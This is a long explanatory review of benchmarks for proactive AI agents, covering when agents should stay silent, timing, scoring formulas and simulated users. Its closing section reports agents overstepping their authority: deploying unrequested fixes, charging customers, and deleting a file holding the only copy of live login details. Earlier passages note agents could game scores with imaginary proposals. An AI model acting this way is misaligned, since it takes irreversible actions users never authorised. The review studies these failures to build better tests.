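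The judge, GPT-5 mini, matched human labels on 89.2% of the judgments in a sample of 60 problem-proposal pairs, about as often as the human graders matched one another. Replacing it with either of two other models left the proposed method in first place but changed the scores. For example, identification coverage for GPT-5 mini's proposals rose from 67.6% with the original judge to 82.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

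*Coverage* can't fall when an agent makes extra proposals, and the F1 score in *TIDE* does little to penalise them, because it leaves out every proposal that matches no planted problem. An agent could report ten imaginary problems in each workspace without lowering either score. *TIDE* reports precision separately for GPT-5 mini and finds that templates improved it. But GPT-5 mini used an average of 9.2 of its ten permitted rounds on workspaces with at most six problems, so it usually kept proposing until it was close to the limit.

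## Testing when the agent should stay silent

Every case in PROBE, the benchmark of invented offices, contains a problem, so it cannot test whether an agent speaks too often. For most of a working day, the agent should say nothing. The developer at the online shop edits files, answers messages and runs tests for hours, and something worth an interruption happens perhaps once or twice a day.

A better test scores the agent's choice at each decision point, a moment when it can intervene or stay silent. In their survey, Tang and colleagues recommend that builders fix the complete stream of decision points in advance. A builder who picks them afterwards will probably pick the interesting ones. Builders should also state where the points come from, such as equal slices of time, events like a new email, or the stages of a task.

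Including idle activity in a test can greatly lower an agent's accuracy, as Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIRA-Bench*. Their benchmark has 100 recordings of phone and computer use, each a sequence of about 32 screenshots. The agent must suggest what the user is likely to want next, such as booking a table at a restaurant mentioned in a chat. Every recording includes idle scrolling, aimless browsing or switching between apps. With these stretches removed, GPT-5.2's suggestions were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 51% when they were left in. The model found about 84% of the users' real needs in both cases, so a test without idle activity would have missed how often it makes suggestions the user doesn't need.

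### Why accuracy favours an agent that never speaks

Suppose a tester watches two agents at the shop for 40 working hours and scores each at the same 200 decision points. At ten of these, there is a real problem the developer would want to hear about. *Prevalence*, the share of decision points that call for an intervention, is therefore 5%. One agent never speaks, and the other speaks 28 times and is right eight times.

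| | Never speaks | Speaks 28 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real problems reported | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False interventions | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Precision | Not defined | 29% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | Not defined | 0.42 |
| False interventions per hour | 0 | 0.5 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to stay silent. The silent agent gets 190 of 200 right and the talkative one 178, so the silent agent scores higher even though it reports no problems. *Precision* is the share of interventions that were right (8 of 28 for the talkative agent), and *recall* is the share of real problems that the agent reported (8 of 10). PROBE uses F1, which combines precision and recall. Tang and colleagues recommend also reporting *false interventions per hour*, which here is the 20 needless interruptions divided by the 40 hours of observation.

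Whether the second agent is worth having depends on how much time its catches save and its false alarms waste, which these numbers don't measure. If each real catch saves the developer 30 minutes, the eight catches save 240. If each false alarm wastes 10 minutes, the 20 false alarms waste 200, and she gains 40 minutes overall. If each wastes 15, they waste 300, and she loses 60. The result reverses because the agent's precision of 29% is above the break-even threshold in the first case (25%) but below it in the second (33%).

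Precision also depends heavily on how many quiet points the tester includes. The talkative agent interrupts at 20 of the 190 quiet points, or about 11%. If the tester kept all ten problems but only ten of the quiet points, the agent would make about one false intervention, and its precision would rise from 29% to about 88% even though it interrupted at the same rate. Readers therefore need to know the prevalence of problems in the test to interpret the precision.

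Researchers also calculate "false alarm" rates from different totals. Lu and colleagues report the share of an agent's proposals that were unwanted, which would be 71% for the talkative agent. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) reports the share of quiet points at which the agent spoke, which would be 11% for the same agent.

Even a low rate of the second kind can mean many interruptions. Talukder and Haque studied assistants that follow a conversation and offer a hint of one to three words at a pause, such as a name the user is trying to remember. Their test set has 28,058 pauses from 866 partly synthetic conversations, and 11.96% of the pauses call for a hint. A small model that decided when to speak spoke at only 3.5% of the pauses that didn't call for a hint, but that is still about one needless hint per conversation.

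Good timing doesn't guarantee a useful message either. Roughly three-quarters of this system's hints came at a pause that called for one, but only 24% of all hints also matched the expected words. That 24% is a lower limit on the share of useful hints, because Talukder and Haque counted synonyms as wrong.

### Labelling without hindsight

The label for a decision point should depend only on what the agent could have known at that moment. In the payment scenario, silence is right on the first day, when a release note is the only evidence. An annotator who knows that the team started its migration a week later might call that silence a missed opportunity.

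Hindsight can also make a good warning look bad. Suppose the shop's server is about to run out of disk space, and the hosting company happens to enlarge the disk that night. Nothing fails, so an annotator who sees the whole week might mark a warning as needless. But the agent should have warned the developer, given the evidence available that afternoon.

Bui and Evangelopoulos describe a way to collect labels that avoids this problem. The builder keeps a timestamped log of a developer's normal work, including code changes, tickets, test results and messages. The agent runs in "shadow mode", making decisions without showing them to anyone. The builder then samples decision points both from moments when the agent had something to report and from quiet periods. For each one, annotators see only the log entries up to that time. They choose the best action, list any acceptable alternatives, and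 note which facts a good message must mention.

The labels would be unreliable if we assumed that the agent should have raised every task the developer later completed, or that every warning she dismissed was a mistake. She may have been busy when she dismissed it. Tang and colleagues also point out that user reactions exist only for moments when the agent spoke. When it stayed silent, the user had nothing to accept or reject, so we can't tell from the log of reactions whether the silence was right.

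Later events are still useful for finding candidates. For example, the builder can learn from the fix for a recorded bug that the code was faulty in March. Annotators must then decide whether the code and documents available in March gave the agent enough reason to speak.

### Deciding whether the user needed help

Lu and colleagues' benchmark, ProactiveBench, tests agents on 233 events from real computer use in coding, writing and daily life. At each event the agent proposes a task or says nothing. Lu and colleagues had three people judge each proposal in a set. The annotators could accept a proposal, reject it, or reject all the proposals for an event because nothing in it called for help. The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate these judgments and used it to grade the agents.

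The agents of 2024 hardly ever stayed silent. GPT-4o met 98% of users' needs, but only 48% of its proposals were acceptable. The published percentages imply that it made proposals at about 95% of the test events. A version of Qwen2-7B that Lu and colleagues had trained on 6,790 synthetic events got the highest F1 score, 66.5%, and it made proposals at about 98% of the test events.

So the model with the best score almost never stayed silent. It scored well because F1 does not count correct silences and about half of its proposals were acceptable. An agent that spoke at every event and was right half the time would get an F1 of 66.7%. To test restraint, a benchmark needs a smaller share of events that call for a proposal, or a separate score for events where the agent should stay silent.

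The grading model was also least reliable when the agent stayed silent. It agreed with the majority human verdict in every case where the agent had spoken, but in only 83% of cases where the agent had said nothing. Another scoring rule made agents look less intrusive than they were. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o offer up to three proposals at once and counted the set as a success if one was acceptable, its share of false alarms fell from 52% to 36%, even though the user would have had more to read at each interruption.

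*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on recorded user behaviour. The recordings cover more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and are divided into 28,528 events, with a new event each time the user switched application. In 7,222 events, about a quarter, the user turned to a language model such as DeepSeek or Gemini. The benchmark counts each of these as a moment when a proactive agent should have offered help.

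This label is cheap and doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion. It also preserves the natural rhythm of requests, which tend to come in bursts. The ProAgentBench team measured this with a burstiness score,

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ),

where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular requests score −1, and strongly clustered ones approach 1. People scored 0.787. When a language model decided at which of the same moments to ask for help, the score was only 0.166. A builder who lets a language model invent the timing of needs will probably get a stream that is too even.

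A past request to a chatbot is a weak proxy for needing help. It shows that the user wanted something from the chatbot, but not that they would have welcomed an interruption a minute earlier. This measure also counts people who needed help but didn't ask as needing none.

More seriously, the label covers only needs the user had already noticed. If the developer never saw the notice from the payment company, she would not ask a chatbot about it, so a correct warning would count as a false intervention. ProAgentBench therefore cannot test whether an agent finds hidden problems. The survey by Tang and colleagues, which shares three authors with ProAgentBench, also describes the label as a proxy for need.

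The choice of quiet moments affects the scores as well. ProAgentBench leaves out periods of inactivity and uses quiet moments that resemble the ones before a request. Among models that received only a prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy, at 64.4%, with a precision of 60.8% and a recall of 81.1%. These figures imply that half the test points called for help and that the model spoke at about 52% of the others. If it behaved the same way in a stream where 5% of the points called for help, its precision would be about 8%.

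An agent's precision would probably be higher in real use than on a test made up of difficult cases, because most moments when it should stay silent are less confusing. Difficult cases are good for comparing models, but estimating how often an agent would bother somebody requires a representative sample. A benchmark can include both if it reports them separately.

### Recordings in which nothing needs doing

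A stricter test of restraint uses a whole recording in which the agent should never speak. Some PIRA-Bench recordings contain only aimless activity, and their answer keys are empty. Three people labelled every recording, and Chai and colleagues kept a need in the answer key only if at least two of them identified it.

Chai and colleagues count the average number of suggestions, n, that an agent makes per recording with an empty key, and convert it into a restraint score:

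restraint = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n)).

An agent that makes no suggestions scores 1 for restraint. The final score multiplies restraint by the average F1 on the other recordings, so an agent that never speaks gets zero overall.

GPT-5.2 had a restraint score of 0.31 in the basic setup, or about eight invented suggestions per recording. It made about 2.6 per recording in a framework that tracks unfinished tasks and lets the model choose "idle" at each step. People made about one in every 25 recordings. The best model, Seed-1.8, had a final score of 28 out of 100, compared with 90 for people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key consists of other people's judgements and the people tested took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.

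The number of invented suggestions is easier to interpret than the restraint score. Because of the logarithm, the first invented suggestion lowers the score from 1 to 0.59, but the ninth lowers it only from 0.313 to 0.303. A real user might well switch the assistant off before the ninth.

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests silence on a larger scale, using 400 videos for assistants that watch and listen continuously. In 290 of the videos, the assistant has to help at least once, for example by warning somebody about a hazard. These videos require 555 interventions in total. In the other 110 videos, the assistant should stay silent throughout.

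Some of the videos come in pairs with the same setting and nearly the same events. In one video a hazard needs attention, and in the other somebody has already dealt with it. This prevents an assistant from scoring well by reacting to every stove or staircase.

| | Silent videos with no output | Required interventions correct and on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Gander | 99.1% | 1.1% |
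| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| MOSS-VL | 82.7% | 5.8% |
| AURA | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| JoyAI | 0.0% | 20.0% |

Three of the twelve models tested spoke less than people did in videos where the agent should stay silent, but this doesn't mean they had better judgement. Gander also said nothing in 260 of the 290 videos that required help, so its silence doesn't show that it could tell when help was needed. JoyAI made the most correct interventions but spoke in every video where it should have stayed silent. No model handled more than 4.5% of the videos requiring help without a mistake, compared with 53% for people.

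Changing how often a model speaks can improve its score for correct interventions while worsening its score for staying silent, or the reverse. When Hong and colleagues repeated the task instructions to Gemini 3.8 Live every five seconds, its share of correct interventions rose from 3.4% to 20.5%, but its unwanted responses rose from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute in which it should have been silent. A developer who published only the first result could claim a sixfold improvement.

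*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a similar contrast in written conversations, where about 13% of decision points called for an intervention. GPT-4o spoke at only 6.5% of the points where it should have stayed silent, but it missed every opportunity to help. GPT-5.1 spoke at 47% of the points where it should have stayed silent and missed 31% of the opportunities. The sample had at most 400 decision points, so the figures for missed opportunities are based on a few dozen cases at most.

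Omni-Life has two limits as a test of initiative. It gives each model a written task that describes what to watch for, so it tests whether the model can stay silent while watching, not whether it notices something nobody mentioned. Also, 93 of the 110 videos in which the model should stay silent are synthetic, and the other 17 are too few to show how often an assistant would interrupt a real household when nothing is wrong.

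### Matching interventions to time windows

A correct intervention can still come at the wrong time. In one Omni-Life video, the assistant has to report that a lift door has opened, and the report is useful between 18.75 and 21.75 seconds. MOSS-VL reported it at 24.18 seconds. PIRA-Bench would not detect a delay like this, because it compares the agent's suggestions for a whole recording with the answer key, regardless of when the agent made them.

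To score timing, a builder gives each required intervention a time window, then pairs each window with at most one of the agent's interventions, using no intervention twice. Tang and colleagues choose the pairing with the most matches and break ties by the smallest total distance from the ideal moments.

Suppose two warnings would be useful to the developer at the shop, one between 14:00 and 14:30 and the other between 15:00 and 15:10. The agent speaks at 13:20, 14:05, 14:10 and 15:12. The message at 13:20 is too early. Only one of the two messages in the first window can count as a match, and the other is a repeat. The message at 15:12 is too late, so it counts as a false intervention and the second window counts as a missed opportunity. One match from four interventions gives a precision of 25%, and one match for two windows gives a recall of 50%, so F1 is 0.33.

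The rule on repeated warnings is a little harsh in a fixed recording, because the developer cannot react to the first warning and the agent cannot tell whether she has seen it. But without the rule, an agent could raise its precision by repeating every good warning.

The windows should reflect how long help remains useful. A standard window of a few seconds or minutes would allow as much time for a warning about a falling child as for one about an expiring contract, although it is easier to apply. In *ProAgent* (2025), a test of an assistant that uses sensor data, users marked the periods in which they would have accepted help. Such labels are probably the most direct source for setting the windows, although users can mark only the needs they know about.

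A builder can check how much the exact time limits matter by changing them. Hong and colleagues extended every window in Omni-Life by ten seconds and regraded the same responses. No model's recall rose by more than six percentage points, so most of the failures were missing or incorrect responses rather than late ones. Tang and colleagues also recommend reporting how early or late each matched intervention was, since two agents with the same F1 can differ in this.

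### Three proposed scores for a stream of decisions

Bui and Evangelopoulos propose three scores for agents that watch a developer's work over time, but they report no measured results. At each decision point, the agent chooses whether to notify the developer, ask a question, draft a piece of work or stay silent.

*Insight Decision Quality* (IDQ) is the average score for the agent's choices:

IDQ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T,

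where T is the number of decision points and each s lies between 0 and 1. The best action earns 1, and a reasonable but weaker one earns part of that. In the payment scenario, the best actions are to stay silent, then notify the developer and finally draft the change. An agent that warned her on the first day, said nothing later and then drafted the change on request would score 0, 0 and 1, for an IDQ of 0.33.

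The *Context Grounding Score* (CGS) measures whether the agent's messages use the right evidence. For each message, the tester calculates an F1 score by comparing the facts the agent cites with the facts in the answer key. If the cited facts don't support the message's claims, the message scores 0. The CGS is the average score over all messages.

The key for the payment warning contains five facts: the release note, the affected code, the ticket, the test warnings and the chat thread. Suppose the agent cites the release note, the affected code and an unrelated calendar entry. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/5, so the message scores 0.5. If the agent sends no message, the CGS does not apply.

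*Learning Lift* (LL) measures whether feedback improves later decisions. The tester runs two copies of the agent on the same later decision points, one that could learn from the developer's earlier reactions and one that could not:

LL = IDQ of the learning copy − IDQ of the frozen copy.

If the learning copy scores 0.80 and the frozen copy scores 0.70, the lift is 0.10. To measure lift, a benchmark needs situations that recur without being identical, such as several low-priority warnings during periods of concentrated work, followed by an urgent warning.

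IDQ has the same weakness as accuracy when most decision points are quiet. In the 200-point example, an agent that never speaks would score at least 0.95, because it is right 190 times and no mistake can score below 0. The agent that reports eight of the ten problems would score 0.89 if its mistakes scored 0. Partial credit for mistakes could narrow the gap, but it would have to be generous to put the second agent ahead.

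Learning Lift has the same problem. Suppose the developer dismisses a few of the talkative agent's false alarms and the learning copy responds by never speaking again. Its IDQ would rise from 0.89 to 0.95, a lift of 0.06, even though it would now miss every problem. A builder can prevent this by calculating IDQ separately for the points that call for an intervention and those that call for silence. The silent agent's score would then fall from 0.80 to 0 on the first group and rise from 0.89 to 1 on the second.

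## Simulating users and events that respond to the agent

A builder can calculate timing scores from a recording of somebody's work, but the person in the recording can't react to the agent. Suppose that on Monday the agent tells the developer at the online shop about the payment company's notice. A real developer might start the migration that afternoon. In the recording, she carries on as if nobody had told her, so the test warnings still appear on Tuesday and the team still discusses the migration on Wednesday. The agent keeps seeing evidence of a problem that its warning might have solved, and the tester can't tell whether the warning helped.

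In live work, the user may also solve the problem first. An agent that waits too long may have nothing left to do, and one that acts too soon may duplicate what the user is doing. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that only interaction with a real or simulated user can evaluate a proactive agent faithfully. This is a little too strong, because a recording works well enough for scoring one decision at a time, though not when the score depends on what happens next.

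A script with one conditional rule can make a simulated user respond to the agent to a limited extent. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 scenarios in which a simulated user works through an ordered list of needs and skips any that the agent has already met. The paper's agent, which prepares material between the user's messages, needed an average of 6.9 turns, compared with 8.1 for a reactive agent. But the user would have raised every need eventually, so the test measures effort saved, not whether the agent finds problems the user would have missed.

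### A user who works alongside the agent

PARE-Bench (Nathani et al., April 2026) has 143 tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, calendar and shopping. A language model plays the phone's owner, and the agent under test watches and offers help.

The simulated user can do only what the current screen allows. Each app is a *finite state machine*, with a fixed set of states (here, screens) and rules for which actions lead from one to another. To email a file, the user must open a draft, add the recipient, attach the file and press send. The agent can do this with a single function call. It also receives the full text of new messages and sees everything the user does, while the user gets shortened notifications and cannot see the agent's actions.

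The agent has two modes. In *observe* mode, it can read data from any app but cannot change anything, and it ends each turn by waiting or proposing a specific task. If the user accepts the proposal, the agent switches to *execute* mode, where it can use every function to carry it out. The agent goes back to observing after it finishes the task or if the user rejects the proposal.

In one task, the user has saved several apartments in a property app, and an email arrives about the budget. The user sees only a shortened notification. The agent reads the whole email, looks up the saved apartments and finds that several cost more than the monthly limit. It lists these and proposes removing them. Once the user agrees, the agent removes them, and the benchmark checks that only apartments within the limit remain.

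The agent could fail this task by missing the connection between the email and the saved list, or by removing the wrong apartments. It could also make a vague offer to "help with the apartments", which the simulated user has instructions to reject. If the agent spoke too early, the user might ignore the proposal and open the email first.

Nathani and colleagues ran each task four times:

| Agent | Average success | Success in at least one run | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
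| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 60.8% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 57.3% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

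Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded equally often, but Claude interrupted less and the user accepted more of its proposals. The user accepted Qwen's proposals nearly as often as Gemini 3 Flash's, but Qwen succeeded less than half as often, so its main weakness was probably carrying out the work.

The success rate counts the combined result of the user's and the agent's actions, so the user could finish a task alone. Gemma's 3.0% suggests that this rarely happens within the ten-turn limit. A run without an agent would measure how often it does, and would be easy to add to any benchmark of this kind.

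PARE-Bench comes closer to everyday proactive help than a test that orders the agent to find a problem. But the simulated user starts with a goal, such as putting a meeting with Alice on the calendar, and works towards it while the agent watches, so the agent has to infer what the user already wants. The simulated user is also instructed to reject any proposal that isn't clearly related to recent notifications or the user's own actions. It would probably turn down an agent that found an old, unnoticed problem in the phone's data.

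### Requirements that the user leaves out

Tasks in *π-Bench* (May 2026) usually start with a request that leaves out much of what the user needs. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden requirements and are divided among five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, and some later tasks depend on preferences or files from earlier ones.

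For example, the researcher asks for a week's meal plan in the 20 to 30 yuan range. He doesn't mention that the plan should suit his body profile, count macronutrients, use a particular table layout and include a backup plan. The agent can work out all of this from earlier context. He eventually states any requirements the agent has neither met nor asked about, one at a time.

The proactivity score for a task is

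proactivity = (M + Q) / (M + Q + U),

where M is the number of hidden requirements the agent meets unasked, Q the number it draws out with a specific question, and U the number the user has to supply. Suppose the agent remembers the body profile, counts the macronutrients and asks about the table layout, but never considers a backup plan. Its score is (2 + 1)/4, or 75%. Asking "anything else?" earns nothing.

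A separate completion score measures the share of checklist items the agent has satisfied by the end. By then the user has supplied every missing requirement, so an agent can wait and still do well. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5.4 on completion (61.6% against 65.6%) but scored much lower on proactivity (43.1% against 67.0%). Seed2.0 Pro scored higher on proactivity (58.4%) than on completion (52.1%). The gap between the two scores was especially wide in legal handovers, where the nine models averaged 84.1% for completion and 38.1% for proactivity. They could usually draft the document but often left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work.

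In *π-Bench*, memory of earlier sessions mattered more for proactivity than for task completion. Removing the sessions that a task depended on lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 percentage points and completion by 2.5.

Kimi's low proactivity score is partly due to the averaging, which gives every task equal weight. If all hidden requirements are pooled instead, Kimi met or asked about 54% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53%. On the official measure, Gemini scored 57.1%, 14 points above Kimi. The two scores clearly measure different things, but one model's gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

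The formula also gives a question as much credit as meeting the requirement directly, and it doesn't penalize asking too many questions. An agent could raise its score by asking fifteen specific questions at the start of every task. The tested models didn't do this. They drew out only 8% to 12% of the requirements by asking and met 44% to 63% without asking.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both unnecessary questions and failures to ask necessary ones. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one experiment, the agent received either the full issue or the vague one and could question a simulated user who had the full text. The simulated user answered only from that text and said it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

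When the prompt allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 56% of the vague issues and 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt stressed that asking was critical to success, it asked about 82% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts. When the prompt moderately encouraged questions, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 91% of the vague issues and 95% of the complete ones, so missing information did not make it more likely to ask.

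Asking did help. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask about the vague issues. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama reached 54% of its own. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but the paired design is worth copying. One weakness is that GPT-4o removed more code and error messages than real users typically omit, which should make the gaps easier to notice.

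An agent can also ask for information that it will need only in a later task. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated users hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded events. The user answers questions during ordinary tasks but is offline later, when an invitation to a crowded event arrives. Without special prompting, all eight models scored at least 62 percentage points lower on the later tasks than they did when told the relevant preference. Prompting them to ask closed at most 15.5% of the gap.

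### Events that arrive during a task

*Gaia2* (2026), Meta's successor to GAIA, adds time limits, ambiguous requests, and events that arrive while the agent works, some of them irrelevant. A checker examines the actions that change something, such as sending a message, instead of only a final answer. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the platform Gaia2 runs on, describes 800 scenarios and 320 variations on them.

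Suppose a user asks the agent to book a table for Friday and to move the booking if a guest replies that she will be late. The reply arrives while the agent is doing something else, and the agent has to notice it and change the booking. This is harder than answering a fixed question. *ARE* describes such behaviour as proactively initiating actions, but it isn't proactive by Tang and colleagues' definition, because the user set the task and named the event that matters. Responding well to an event the user never mentioned could be proactive under that definition.

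Nathani and colleagues built PARE-Bench on this platform. They explain that in the original version, a simulated user gives the agent instructions but cannot operate the apps. Their main changes were to let the user operate the apps and to remove the instructions to the agent.

*UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, July 2026) describes its benchmark as a test of proactive agents. The benchmark has 400 realistic tasks, such as reading a paper, exporting its citation and writing a note about it in another program. Every task begins with an instruction, and a simulated user can then send up to two follow-up messages about visible faults in the work. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 47.5% of the tasks.

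UniClawBench therefore measures whether an agent can complete stated work and improve it after feedback. Some tasks require initiative within the task, because the agent must decide which files or websites to investigate. None tests whether the agent would start work on a problem that nobody raised. Chen and colleagues define proactive agents as ones that initiate actions and pursue goals autonomously, but their tasks test only the pursuit of goals.

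In their results, GPT-5.4 passed 40.7% of the tasks in an agent framework called OpenClaw but only 29.0% in a lighter one called Nanobot. Scores on proactivity tests may also depend on the framework. *π-Bench* tested all its models in a single framework adapted from Nanobot, so its scores may not hold in others.

### Choosing how the simulated user behaves

A benchmark builder has to choose between scripting the simulated user and having a language model play the part. A script is the same for every agent, but it can't respond sensibly to an offer its author didn't foresee. A language model can respond to anything, though its responses then affect the agent's score.

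It is probably best for fixed rules to control what the user knows and wants while a model writes the messages. Hu and colleagues' list of needs works roughly like this. Wu and colleagues go further and keep the hidden preferences out of the simulated user's prompt, so it can't reveal them by accident. A separate classifier checks whether the agent's question matches a preference and passes on the answer only if it does. UniClawBench separates the user from the grader, also to prevent accidental leaks.

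To test whether an agent raises problems that nobody has noticed, the simulated user should not know about the problem. In the payment scenario, the simulated developer would be doing her ordinary work, unaware of the withdrawal notice. If the agent told her about it, she could check the evidence and change her plans; otherwise, the old interface would stop working two weeks later. Parts of the benchmarks described here come close to this, but their users mostly know what they want from the start.

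The choice of model for the user can change which agent wins. Nathani and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks, with four runs each:

| Agent's success rate | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

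The order of the agents by success changed with the simulated user. Claude led by 8.5 points with one user, tied with Gemini with another and trailed it by 8 points with the third. The paper concludes that the ranking stayed the same, which is true of last place, and Claude always had the highest acceptance rate. A claim that one agent is better should therefore hold across several simulated users.

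Simulated users also differ in patience. The user in *π-Bench* keeps supplying missing requirements until none are left, whereas the one in UniClawBench sends at most two follow-ups. In PARE-Bench, the user sometimes set a proposal aside to look for more information, and most of these proposals were still unanswered when the ten turns ran out. A longer limit might have raised the success rates. None of these simulations lets an annoyed user switch the agent off. A builder could add this, for example by muting an agent after three useless proposals, so that it would lose later chances to help if it spoke too often.

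A benchmark should run each task several times to show how reliably the agent completes it. In PARE-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on average 42% of the time, but it succeeded on all four attempts in only 18% of tasks. If each attempt at every task had an independent 42% chance of success, that figure would have been only about 3%. So the agent could do some tasks fairly reliably and hardly ever managed others. Repeated runs don't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, and the published margin of one percentage point on Claude's average covers only variation between runs.

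### How simulated users differ from real ones

The best evidence comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps airline and shop customers. First 451 people and then 31 language models played the customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent for both groups. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

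The simulated customers were easier to deal with. They tended to give all the details at once, while people often said only that they needed help with a return. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. When something went wrong, simulated customers were more likely than people to try another approach and less likely to complain. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism.

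They also combined behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings into a similarity score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. When the researchers rewrote one model's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some features became more human, but the model's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

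*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding and writing. The study compared 24 simulators with real users and found a large gap in behaviour, including simulated behaviour that the real users did not show. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

In a proactivity benchmark, a simulated user who volunteers everything leaves the agent with less to ask about, and one who rates the agent too generously may accept too many interruptions. Simulated users might also accept too few. In PARE-Bench, users played by Qwen accepted 75% to 80% of proposals, while users played by Claude accepted 24% to 50%. Without data from real phone owners, we can't say which is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues' results don't settle this either, because their participants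 played customers who had asked for help, not people an agent had interrupted.

Testing every agent with real people would be slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds. For proactive agents, those people should be busy with their own work when the agent speaks, because someone hired only to judge proposals has no other work for the agent to interrupt.

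## Testing whether the agent stays within its authority

Suppose the agent at the online shop notices that the refund function pays back the list price even when the customer paid less. Without asking, it corrects the code, releases the new version, and charges customers for the excess they received. A benchmark that checks only whether the fault is gone would give this agent full marks and give none to an agent that reports the fault and waits for permission, because the faulty code would still be there when the test ends.

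*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest. An overeager one also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the login details for the live system. A test that checks only whether the folder is tidy would pass both agents. Three of the four agent products in the example deleted the file.

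Many failed interactions between people and agents involve this kind of overreach. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classes 261 of 695 failed interactions (38%) as boundary violations, in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Some agents took actions with consequences when the user had asked for information, and others acted on people or matters the request had never covered. The 38% is a share of failures, so it does not show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

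### Why permission should not have a price

Tang and colleagues argue in their survey that deducting points for unauthorised actions is not enough, because a large enough benefit can always outweigh a deduction. If an unauthorised repair loses 10 points and the agent expects to gain 12 from it, an agent maximising its score would go ahead. Because the agent estimates the gain itself, the agents that most exaggerate their own usefulness would break the rule most often.

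Tang and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the most valuable action from a restricted set. An action a belongs to the set only if

- a verified record shows that the user has permitted a, and
- P(severe loss from a > H) ≤ ε,

where H is the largest loss anyone could accept and ε is the largest tolerable chance of exceeding it. The second condition can rule out even a permitted action. If ε is 1%, an agent with permission to release code must still hold back a release that has a 5% chance of stopping all payments.

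The record changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws permission. Suppose the developer has accepted the agent's last five repairs. She would probably accept a sixth, but she has not yet given permission for it. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask for it, but may not act on the outside world.

Permission also comes in grades. Tang and colleagues separate five, which look like this in the refund case:

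| Permission | What it would allow |
| --- | --- |
| Reading | Looking through the order records |
| Drafting | Writing a repair without applying it |
| Reversible change | Applying the repair where the developer can undo it |
| Outside communication | Emailing the customers who received too much |
| Irreversible commitment | Taking money back from their cards |

Each permission should specify an object, a purpose and a duration. For example, permission to read the refund code this afternoon to translate an email does not allow the agent to read the order records next week.

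Reading is the mildest of the five, but it can still be overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them. One of those seven was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. This looks helpful, and because it changes nothing, a test that only compares the files before and after would miss it.

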